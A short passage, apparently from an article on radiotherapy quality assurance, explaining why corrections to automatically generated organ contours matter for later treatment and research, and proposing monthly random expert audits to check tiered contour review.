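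An edit with no effect on today's plan can still matter later. If the patient needs a second course of radiation, the next planner will want to know how much dose the organ has already received. Researchers also use old contours to work out safe dose limits. Baroudi and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a lung cancer trial in which the mean heart dose differed by 3 Gy between a neural network's contours and the trial's own. A department that takes part in such research may therefore put the heart in a higher tier than the current patient's plan would justify.

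A department that adopts tiers could test them each month by having an expert fully review a random sample of the contours that normally get only a short look. If the expert finds no relevant errors in 150 of these contours, the true error rate in that group is probably below 2%. If several contours contain relevant errors, the organ or type of patient belongs in a higher tier.
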